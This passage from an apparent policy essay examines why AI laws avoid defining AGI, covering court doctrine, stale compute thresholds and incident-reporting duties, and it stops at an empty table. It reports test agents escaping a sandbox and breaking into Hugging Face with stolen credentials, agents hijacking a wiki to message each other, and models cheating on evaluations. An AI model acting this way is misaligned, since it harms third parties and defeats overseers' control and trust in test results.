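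The Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The act defines the term, but too loosely to settle every case. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to count as small.

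In 2011 a federal court upheld the rule under a doctrine called Chevron deference, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The judges found the act ambiguous about motors of 1 to 3 horsepower and the department's definition reasonable.

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. If the manufacturers sued today, the department could still argue that Congress had implicitly let it define the term, but it would be less likely to win. If that argument failed, the judges would choose whichever of the two definitions fitted the act better. The department's expertise would matter only as far as it persuaded them.

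Suppose Congress required a licence for "artificial general intelligence" and told the Commerce Department to enforce it, but didn't tell the department to define the term. The department might decide that AGI means matching a typical professional at 90% of office tasks. A developer whose model manages 92% could reply that a general intelligence must also be able to learn an unfamiliar job, and call expert witnesses who agree. The motor makers and the Energy Department at least agreed on how to measure horsepower, but judges in an AGI case would have to choose what to measure as well as where to draw the line.

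In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan listed rules on AI development among the questions on which courts would now have the main say. *Legal Considerations* suggests that she somewhat overstated the problem, because Congress can still expressly direct an agency to define a term. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives an example from the federal pesticide act, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the administrator declares to be one. Congress could let an agency define AGI in the same way, but the agency would still need a test that companies could apply.

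Broad powers also carry legal risks. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the "technical conditions" for frontier models, a phrase taken from Executive Order 14110. BIS uses a computing threshold for ten years, then switches to a test of capabilities after somebody finds a way to build leading models with little computation. A court that disliked regulation might rule that Congress had never clearly authorised a wider licensing system with less objective criteria.

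The nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give to agencies. The limit is loose for now, because a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both in 1935. But Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in 2019 that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions itself and let agencies fill in details. If a majority of the Court adopted his view, an instruction to "define AGI" might not give an agency enough guidance under an important licensing law.

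The safest course under these doctrines is for the statute to set a measure, state its purpose, and expressly let an agency change both the measure and the threshold. A power to change only the threshold would be easier to defend in court, but it would be useless if computation no longer indicated capability.

### Slow rules

Even an agency with clear authority usually has to publish a proposal, take and answer comments, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. Van Arsdale and Frazier report agency estimates of six months to more than four years for the whole process. The average is about 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. A White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months.

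If the computation used to train frontier models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 8 times in 1.5 years and 128 times in 3.5 years. If an agency proposed a threshold just above the largest training run, dozens of models could pass it before the rule took effect.

Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline, or by letting an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. Agencies can also skip steps for "good cause". Van Arsdale and Frazier cite a 1992 case about an agency that had for decades set weekly limits on farm produce sales without the usual notice, because it couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. BIS waived the usual 30-day wait when it restricted chip sales to China in October 2023.

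Congress can also tie a definition to an outside standard that experts keep revising. The federal definition of "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book of medicines, and includes its future editions, whereas an agency writing a regulation has to name a particular edition. A statute could similarly refer to an AI benchmark that a standards body updates every year, and the definition would change without a new law. But there is no agreed test for AGI that a statute could refer to.

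A forecast date would have little use in the operative part of a statute. An expiry date or a deadline for an agency's report affects what people must do, but "AGI will arrive by 2030" imposes no duty. If a statute used that forecast to start a duty in 2030, the duty would begin whether or not AGI had arrived.

But American administrative law can't explain every text. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 eight months before *Loper Bright*, and the case has no force in the EU or the UK. Legislation does document a general need for rules that companies can check. California's SB 53, for example, directs officials who review its definitions to consider how simply a company can determine whether it is covered. The claim that *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine led any drafter to leave out AGI is only an inference.

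### Writing for two audiences

Court cases matter even less for America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, because it makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies but places no legal duties on companies. It still omits AGI, as CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from a Washington security think tank, notes with approval. The plan instead warns, for example, that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", a line quoted in Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025).

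The plan's main staff writer was Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he had written both for Washington as it was in 2025 and for the same people in the near future, when they would be "30% more AGI pilled" (more convinced that AGI is coming), and later 50%. He hoped they would then reread the plan and see things they had missed.

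Ball gave the example of a passage that refers indirectly to the military taking over the country's data centres in a national crisis. He thinks few people noticed because the language was "sufficiently mundane".

Ball's account is the best documented case of an official choosing words to suit readers with different expectations about AI. It is limited evidence because he gave it almost a year later, when events had made foresight look good, and he didn't say that he had left out the term "AGI" for this reason. He now thinks the plan should have said more explicitly that it was about general-purpose agents "that can do all kinds of stuff".

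Ball avoided referring to AGI, but according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, he takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He recommends "robust" measures that people are unlikely to regret, rather than a bet on one vision of the future.

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before 2030, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. Executive Order 14110, the administration's main text on AI, mentions neither AGI nor any such date. But Buchanan gave this view after he left office in 2025, and he may have been less sure when the order was written in 2023.

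Officials elsewhere have also discussed AGI more than their documents suggest. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Husan Chahal of OpenAI was comparing how seven governments described the risks of AI. According to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, Chahal told Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, that only Britain's policy documents discussed long-term existential risks, but that AGI came up in officials' conversations with varying frequency. It came up almost daily for Tang, the transcript shows.

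### Getting a text cleared

Before the White House issues a policy, every agency with a stake in it normally reviews the draft. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball explained that agencies sometimes ask for conflicting changes, and whoever "holds the pen" has to choose between them. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which turned one review into 20 to 40 smaller ones. Agencies saw the whole plan only at the last minute.

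Ball's reasons were that a wider review would have taken longer and made a leak more likely. In an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said that a wider review would probably also have eliminated some good ideas, and that officials often leak a draft because they want to stop something in it.

A date for AGI would be hard to get through such a review. If a draft said that AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2029, the Labor Department would have to explain why its employment projections assume otherwise, and the Treasury would have to consider the effect on income tax. If the draft leaked, the prediction would make headlines. Every agency could approve a draft saying that advanced AI "may significantly affect the labour market" without changing its forecasts.

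Ball did not mention AGI when he described the review process, so the idea that clearance kept the term out is an inference. The review is also stricter for binding texts. Ball could design his own procedure for his plan because it said what agencies "should" do, but the accompanying executive orders used "shall" and went through the traditional procedure. If clearance does discourage bold claims about AI, the effect should be strongest in legally binding documents.

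Officials also find it hard to retract what they have published. Ball compared federal policy to a big ship, and said he missed being able to drop an idea once he had decided it was wrong. A forecast of AGI would be particularly awkward to retract. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it in 2026. She could revise the estimate in a speech, but if it had been written into the budget regulation, the EU would have had to amend the regulation or leave a discredited date in it.

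### Words chosen for an audience

A text that doesn't mention timelines can also win votes from people who disagree about them. A legislator who expects AGI in 2028, one who expects it in 2050 and one who thinks it will never arrive might all vote for a bill that makes the largest developers report their safety tests. If the bill's preamble said AGI was likely by 2030, the last two would have to endorse a claim they thought was false.

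Ball described a similar aim for the Action Plan. He said President Trump's coalition held many different views on AI, and he wanted the plan to include steps that people could agree on. The differences he described were mostly about regulation, social media and children rather than the date of AGI. He also said the range of acceptable opinion within the administration was one reason the plan said little about governing AI.

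People may find it easier to agree on specific dangers than on AGI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 70% of respondents said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development, an answer that did not require them to agree about general intelligence.

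But people can prepare for several futures and still use the term AGI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, referred to AGI in its advice on the Action Plan while asking for policies "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios". In September 2025 policymakers met at the Capitol to discuss "no-regrets" actions the government could take, and the organisers' account of the meeting, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), uses the term in its title. The need for flexible policy therefore doesn't fully explain why others avoid it.

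Part of the answer is how the word sounds. The clearest evidence comes from *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 for people who wanted to influence policy on extreme risks. Its author wanted them to choose terms that described the right systems and had no "unnecessarily negative connotations" for their audience. The main advice was about six terms:

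| Term | What the guide says about its effect on an audience |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Suggests discovery and tends to play well in Washington, at least among Democrats; may make the speaker seem sympathetic to industry; reminded one person of colonialism |
| Advanced AI | Neutral and free of jargon, but the speaker has to explain what counts as advanced |
| General-purpose AI | Less speculative than AGI, and less associated with AI developers |
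| AGI | Like science fiction to many people, and "marketing hype" to some |
| Transformative AI | Jargon, with several meanings even among experts |
| Superintelligence | Like science fiction, and likely to divide people |

The guide cites President Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the Endless Frontier Act, a science funding bill, for the term "frontier". It also warns that talk of AGI might encourage more companies or countries to race towards it. That would give someone who fully expected AGI a reason not to talk about it.

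The guide also includes reasons unrelated to image. One reviewer disliked "AGI" because it sounds precise but isn't, and worried that it suggested a single point at which AI suddenly becomes catastrophic. A commenter quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who regretted the company's emphasis on the term because it stressed generality over competence. He said GPT-3 was general, but nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI.

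The guide shows that some advocates chose words to suit their audience, but not that any government followed their advice. Britain had already started using "frontier AI", as the commenter who quoted Sutskever noted. Some of the advice is also out of date. In 2023 the word "superintelligence" seemed likely to put officials off, but in 2026 a president ordered them to use it.

AI companies also have an interest in which term is used. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI serves AI companies and gives governments an excuse not to deal with present harms. A company raising money has reason to tell investors that AGI is close. But a statute that used the term "AGI" would probably suit a company that wanted no regulation, because the company could say that no current product qualified. "Frontier AI" covers the leading companies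 immediately, but it also presents them as pioneers. These interests are clear enough, but their influence on any particular legal text is mostly inferred.

### The case against the concept

Some critics would leave AGI out of policy even if mentioning it helped win votes. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, draws on a paper he co-wrote about six "traps" that come from treating AGI as the goal of AI research. The trap most relevant to drafting is the illusion that people agree on what AGI is.

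Salvaggio's example is a podcast conversation in which Buchanan and the journalist Ezra Klein kept changing what they meant by AGI. They first described it as a system that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better. Later it was a system that could exceed human capabilities "in some cases", which a chess computer did in 1997. They ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a description that Salvaggio says could fit a calculator. Opposing lawyers are unlikely to keep to one meaning if two well-informed people can't do so in a friendly conversation.

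Economic definitions of AGI create other problems. Salvaggio reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested defining it as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, but a trading program might do that by luck. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists definitions such as 10% annual growth in world output. A regulator could confirm that figure only after the year had ended, when the system responsible would already be widely used.

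Another trap, "generality debt", is postponing decisions in the expectation that a future system will make them. Salvaggio's example is using more and more energy in the hope that AGI will solve climate change. A legislature could make the same mistake by putting off rules on bias or fraud until AGI arrived. He also argues that the goal of AGI encourages bad science and excludes people whom AI would affect, such as workers and their unions.

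His claim about timing is weaker. He cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher could believe that scaling alone will fail and still expect a new method to succeed within five years. Most of the traps concern AGI as a research goal, so they are a less direct argument against naming it as a danger to prepare for.

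Tang, by contrast, rejected AGI as a threshold because AI had already crossed it, citing a Microsoft research paper on GPT-4. Using AGI as a threshold "no longer makes sense", the minister said. Tang preferred to think of general intelligence as a spectrum, like a child's development from birth to 18. Officials can therefore avoid the term because they think AGI is far away, because they think it has arrived, or because they can't tell what would count as AGI.

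CNAS welcomed the Action Plan's omission of AGI because the term is arbitrary and has no clear definition. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, criticized the plan for not addressing how to govern AGI or superintelligence. It said the government should consider deterrence between rival powers, controls on computing and tests of whether systems behave as intended. Both could be right, because a government can study those problems without making any duty depend on whether a system counts as AGI.

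### Is "hedge" the right word?

Drafters can hedge to spread risk or to avoid commitment, and the finished texts can look the same. A legislature spreads risk when it chooses a rule because it will have some effect whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2050. An official who writes "may" instead of "will" to avoid embarrassment is avoiding commitment, and the policy may be no better prepared for either date.

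Drafters may also have used capability-agnostic wording for much simpler reasons, such as caring only about present risks, rejecting AGI as a concept, or copying an earlier text.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters hedged between timelines | Drafts or interviews showing that they considered early and late AGI and chose wording to suit both | Ball wrote for readers with different expectations and favours robust measures | Documented in part for the Action Plan; inferred for the computing thresholds |
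| They cared only about present risks | Duties limited to dangers that existing models pose, and no power to update them | Executive Order 14409 concentrates on hacking and followed Mythos Preview | Inferred |
| They rejected the concept | The same office avoids AGI in its planning as well as its rules, and explains why | Britain's Government Office for Science advised against a focus on AGI in 2023; Tang rejected it as a threshold | Documented |
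| They copied an earlier text | Matching wording, including details whose original purpose has lapsed | New York replaced its definition with California's, which uses the number from Executive Order 14110 | Documented for New York; inferred elsewhere |

Concern with present risks does not explain Executive Order 14110 well. The order's threshold was higher than the training computation of any model known at the time, and it listed the evasion of human control as a risk, which another part of the administration considered speculative. Concern with present risks explains Executive Order 14409 better. Ball described the most senior officials as "very reactive" and said that Mythos Preview had prompted them to act.

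Government bodies that reject the concept of AGI sometimes still treat its arrival as possible. Three years after its advice, the Government Office for Science included an early arrival of AGI among its planning scenarios. The EU's AI Act doesn't mention AGI, but in 2025 the European Commission wrote in its AI Continent Action Plan that the next generation of frontier models could be a leap towards it. Officials may speak more freely in documents that aren't binding, or they may only have taken AGI more seriously by 2025.

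A better comparison would keep the authors and the date the same, and the bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 comes close. It defines superintelligence and orders a study of it, so its sponsors plainly didn't reject the idea or care only about existing models. Yet the bill's main duty on developers, which a company could be punished for breaking, depends on a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. This is the strongest evidence that the legal need for a measurable trigger matters regardless of what drafters believe about AGI, though the bill doesn't explain the choice.

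Copying explains well how the wording spread, but not where it started. In 2023 the 10^26 threshold applied only to future models, but by the time California enacted it in September 2025, at least one model had probably exceeded it. A legislature starting afresh to cover only the next generation of models would have chosen a higher number. California may have kept the old one out of habit, because it wanted to include the largest existing models, or because a familiar threshold was easier to enact. Committee records could help distinguish these motives if they showed which other numbers legislators considered and why they rejected them.

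For federal texts, the most useful evidence would be successive drafts with the agencies' comments. A comment such as "we can't define this" beside a deleted "AGI" would support the legal explanation. "This is science fiction" would suggest that the reviewer rejected the concept, and "keep this flexible in case it comes sooner" would suggest a hedge. Such comments may be rare. Ball told Statecraft that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, affects what federal employees are willing to say.

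## How the wording holds up when capabilities jump

The hedged wording has to work even if AI improves faster than drafters expected. After a jump in capability, a rule could miss the dangerous models altogether, or cover them but require too little of their developers.

### How fast a computing threshold goes stale

President Biden's order set its threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If a dangerous ability took exactly that much training computation at the time, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the same ability would take 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three years later. If the requirement fell to a sixth each year, it would take 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

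| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Needed in October 2026 | Falls below the EU's 10^25 in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | September 2027 |
| Twofold, the rate in the British discussion paper | 1.25 × 10^25 | February 2027 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | December 2025 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | February 2025 |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This means the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A threefold yearly reduction is therefore close to the central estimate, and a sixfold reduction is slightly beyond the fast end. The estimate is an average over a decade and measures how well models predict text. It may not hold for hacking or virology, where a single new method might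 bring several years of improvement at once.

A fixed computing threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that cheaper computing pushes ordinary models over the threshold, while better methods let capable models stay under it. The paper gives the example of a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper computing and better methods both contributed to that 200-fold fall, which works out to about 3.8-fold a year.

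Other laws have drifted from their purposes in similar ways. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, expecting digital tape to become the next household format. The act added royalties to the price of digital recorders, but its definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court admitted that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but still ruled against them. The act was obsolete in less than six years. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it defined a self-driving car so broadly that the term covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and replace it.

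People may also exploit a proxy on purpose. A 1967 treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a missile that would come down before completing a full orbit. An AI developer could likewise stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and try to make the model more capable using computation that the law doesn't count.

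### DeepSeek, reasoning models and GPT-5

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, applied to the parameters in use, gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, but V3 did better on most of DeepSeek's tests than Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 11 times as much computation.

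V3 also provides a rough check on the rates in the table. It came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and was at least as good on most published tests, with about a sixth of the estimated computation. A sixfold fall in 21 months is about 2.8-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. One pair of models proves little, but the result would be hard to reconcile with the slowest rate.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3's base model further with reinforcement learning. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models, on mathematics and programming. The EU and California both count the computing used for reinforcement learning towards a model's total, but R1 needed too little of it to reach either threshold. This was a problem for the thresholds whether or not R1 was dangerous, because they were meant to identify the most capable models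 and had missed one of them.

R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's Act nor the American order addressed the computation these models use while running. He suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

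Adding the computation a model uses to answer requests to its training total would not help much. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters and took 10^24 FLOP to train. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, or 10^11, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 5 × 10^13 operations. If a customer asks for 200 attempts at a hard problem, with 50,000 tokens of reasoning each, the model produces 10 million tokens and uses 10^18 operations. This is 20,000 times as much as the short answer and might determine whether the model can break into a network, but it is still only a millionth of the training computation. The customer also makes this choice long after the developer has worked out whether its model is above the threshold.

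Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that many more companies might reach the frontier if progress comes mainly from methods other than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. While pretraining was the main source of progress, only a few rich companies could reach the frontier, and regulators knew who they were. Caputo relied partly on reports that gains from pretraining were levelling off, which he acknowledged others disputed, and the largest training runs have kept growing since. His concern about reasoning models doesn't depend on that slowdown, though, because capability can come from both pretraining and other methods.

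Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI appears to have put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. It has not published a figure for GPT-5, but if the total was below 10^26 operations, California's definition of a frontier model would exclude GPT-5 even though it was more capable than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the decline in computation to be temporary, so GPT-5 is better evidence of a one-generation exception than of a lasting break between computation and capability.

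A computing threshold is usually defended as only a first filter, which officials can apply before anyone can test the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that by the time officials learn what a model can do, someone may already have stolen it or used it for harm. He assumes that capability will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

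The defence is strongest for the first model with a new ability, which will often come from one of the largest training runs, and weaker for the models that follow. If a company first reaches a dangerous ability in June 2026 with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the computing required falls threefold a year, others will be able to do the same with 10^26 FLOP by June 2027 and with less after that. At the sixfold rate, the drop to 10^26 would take only about seven months. Officials could use the time to prepare for models that reach the same ability with less computing, but they can't use the filter to find out when those models arrive. Ansari concludes that computing thresholds are necessary but not sufficient. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model that the filter misses, but California has no equivalent power.

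### The Hugging Face intrusion

The laws face a different test when a developer they already cover builds much more capable models. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. The company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the AI agents to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages.

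According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents then found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

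California's SB 53 was in force and covered OpenAI as a large developer. It requires a company to report a "critical safety incident", but Arnold and Llerena (2026) show in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the term's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to mass casualties. Under those categories, a company that loses control of a model has nothing to report if nobody is hurt.

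The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the intrusion met all its conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques. The agents may simply have tried every available way to complete the task, without hiding anything.
- The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This was probably true, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment.
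- The incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest to prove, since nobody was injured and the known damage was limited.

KQED goes further, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion applies only to tests meant to bring out deception. The practical result was the same, and at a hearing on 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

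A report would have told the public little. It goes to the emergency office, and Arnold and Llerena write that existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, shortens the usual 15-day deadline to 24 hours only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presents this as a change of position.

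SB 53 does cover unreleased models, because large developers must submit summaries of internal risk, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty that depends on a company's own assessments can encourage it to do fewer or less careful ones, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

The EU came closer to requiring a report. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. For one thing, GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and the model involved in a future incident might not be.

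The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not on the market, and MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether to change this. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. Recital 97 partly supports her, because it excludes a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. In October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and lawyers still disagreed about how far the Act reached, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

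| | In force in July 2026? | Did it require a report? | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | Yes, through incident reports and summaries of internal risk |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August | Yes, according to Herbosch | Disputed |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | No, both start in 2027 | No, and they define an incident as California does | Yes, once they are in force |
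| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, but voluntary for developers | No | Only if a developer offers access |

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies during tests, told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Other cases show how much the wording of Article 55 leaves open. OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did file a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, but the Commission would not say when it received the report (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*),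 so outsiders can't judge whether there was undue delay.

California's trigger worked, since SB 53 covered OpenAI without anyone deciding whether its models were AGI. The reporting duty was too narrow because it depended on a fixed list of harms, and naming AGI in the law would not have fixed that. A duty to report any case in which a model enters someone else's computer without permission, during a test or not, would have covered the intrusion and would still apply regardless of how capable the model is.

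Arnold and Llerena recommend a broader rule, under which companies would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose security failures, even if nobody is harmed. A company can't always tell at first whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. Governments need reports partly to find that out, so Arnold and Llerena think it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already knowing the answer.

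### Testing the argument for hedged wording

The argument for leaving AGI and its arrival date out of policy depends on four claims: that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, that a wrong date would be harmful, that officials can update definitions in time, and that the duties suit models of any ability.

Forecasts confirm that AGI timelines are uncertain, but a government can know enough to prepare without being sure of the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures, for example, imply a 20% chance (25% of 80%) that its panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Governments plan for floods that are much less likely than that. Uncertainty is a reason to keep a forecast out of a legal trigger, but it doesn't justify failing to plan for AGI arriving early.

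A wrong date can do harm when a duty depends on it. If a law passed in 2026 started licensing in 2030 and dangerous models appeared in 2028, their developers would need no licence for two years. If such models appeared only in 2050, developers of harmless models would need licences for two decades. A wrong date in a planning document does less harm because officials can revise it. Leaving the date out doesn't stop them from assuming one. Ursula von der Leyen's remark about the EU budget shows that its negotiators assumed human-like reasoning would arrive in 2050. If they had published that assumption, others could have challenged it sooner.

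The claim that the wording can be updated has the weakest record. The EU's computing threshold had not changed almost three years after negotiators agreed on it, and California could take almost two years to change its definition in response to a new danger. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would drop to almost a ninth of its original level during California's delay.

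Export controls on AI chips offer a better example. After the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. The Commerce Department closed this loophole in October 2023. Its secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if companies redesigned a chip around the new limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The department had taken a year to revise the rules, even though it had the power, the staff and a strong political reason to act.

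The claim that the duties suit any level of capability did not hold for SB 53's list of reportable incidents in July. The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is more adaptable, because a provider has to do more as its model becomes more dangerous. But such duties rely on tests, which may become less reliable as models improve. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a model cheats without being noticed, its developer could unknowingly submit wrong results.

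### Does silence about AGI delay preparation?

Critics of hedged wording can argue that a government needs a reason to prepare before a danger is visible. Hiring specialists, building secure facilities and learning how to examine a model take years, and a finance ministry will want to know why it should pay for them now. A forecast that "AI may match most experts by 2029" gives it a reason. If the wording is only that "officials may update the definition as necessary", nobody has to do anything until the update is due, and by then it may be too late to hire anyone.

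The EU's AI Office offers some evidence for this. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos Preview but still had no access to the model. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and the unit responsible for using them had 36 people, according to The Next Web. However, the delay was deliberate, and a shortage of money or applicants could explain the small staff. Nobody has shown that the unit would have been larger if the Act had mentioned AGI.

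Britain is a counterexample. Its official term is "frontier AI" and it has no statute for frontier models, yet The Decoder reports that its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. The American defence act names AGI, and it produced a committee that owes Congress a report. Wording seems to matter less here than whether a government sets up an institution early and funds it. Britain's example doesn't entirely refute the critics, though, because its planners were discussing very capable future systems in 2023, even if their definition didn't mention them, and that discussion may have helped justify the spending.

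Others would rather build resilience than predict AI's progress. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but they recommend measures that would help even if that forecast is wrong, such as better defences and incident reporting. Dean Ball similarly prefers robust measures. For example, a hospital that keeps good backups is safer whether the next attack comes from a criminal, a weak AI or a very strong one.

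The Hugging Face intrusion supports both sides. The victim detected the agents and shut them out without help from a regulator or a forecast, which is what advocates of resilience would hope for. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, unlike many of the organisations that a similar group of agents could attack. Resilience also works better against harms that people can contain and repair than against a new virus, because good detection only limits the damage once the virus is spreading.

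The two camps disagree mostly about how fast capability will grow compared with the time it takes to prepare. If dangerous abilities emerge over ten years, officials can improve defences as they learn from each incident, but if those abilities emerge within six months, a country will have to rely on the people, powers and defences it already has. Resilience does not avoid this problem, because defences also take years to build and somebody has to decide how strong they should be.

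### Four ways to prepare for a jump

Legislators could add several safeguards to hedged wording without defining AGI. These safeguards differ in how well they would handle two kinds of jump in capabilities. In the first, an unreleased model at a leading laboratory becomes far better at hacking. In the second, a small company matches that model using only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as DeepSeek used for V3.

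| Safeguard | Leading laboratory | Small company |
|---|---|---|
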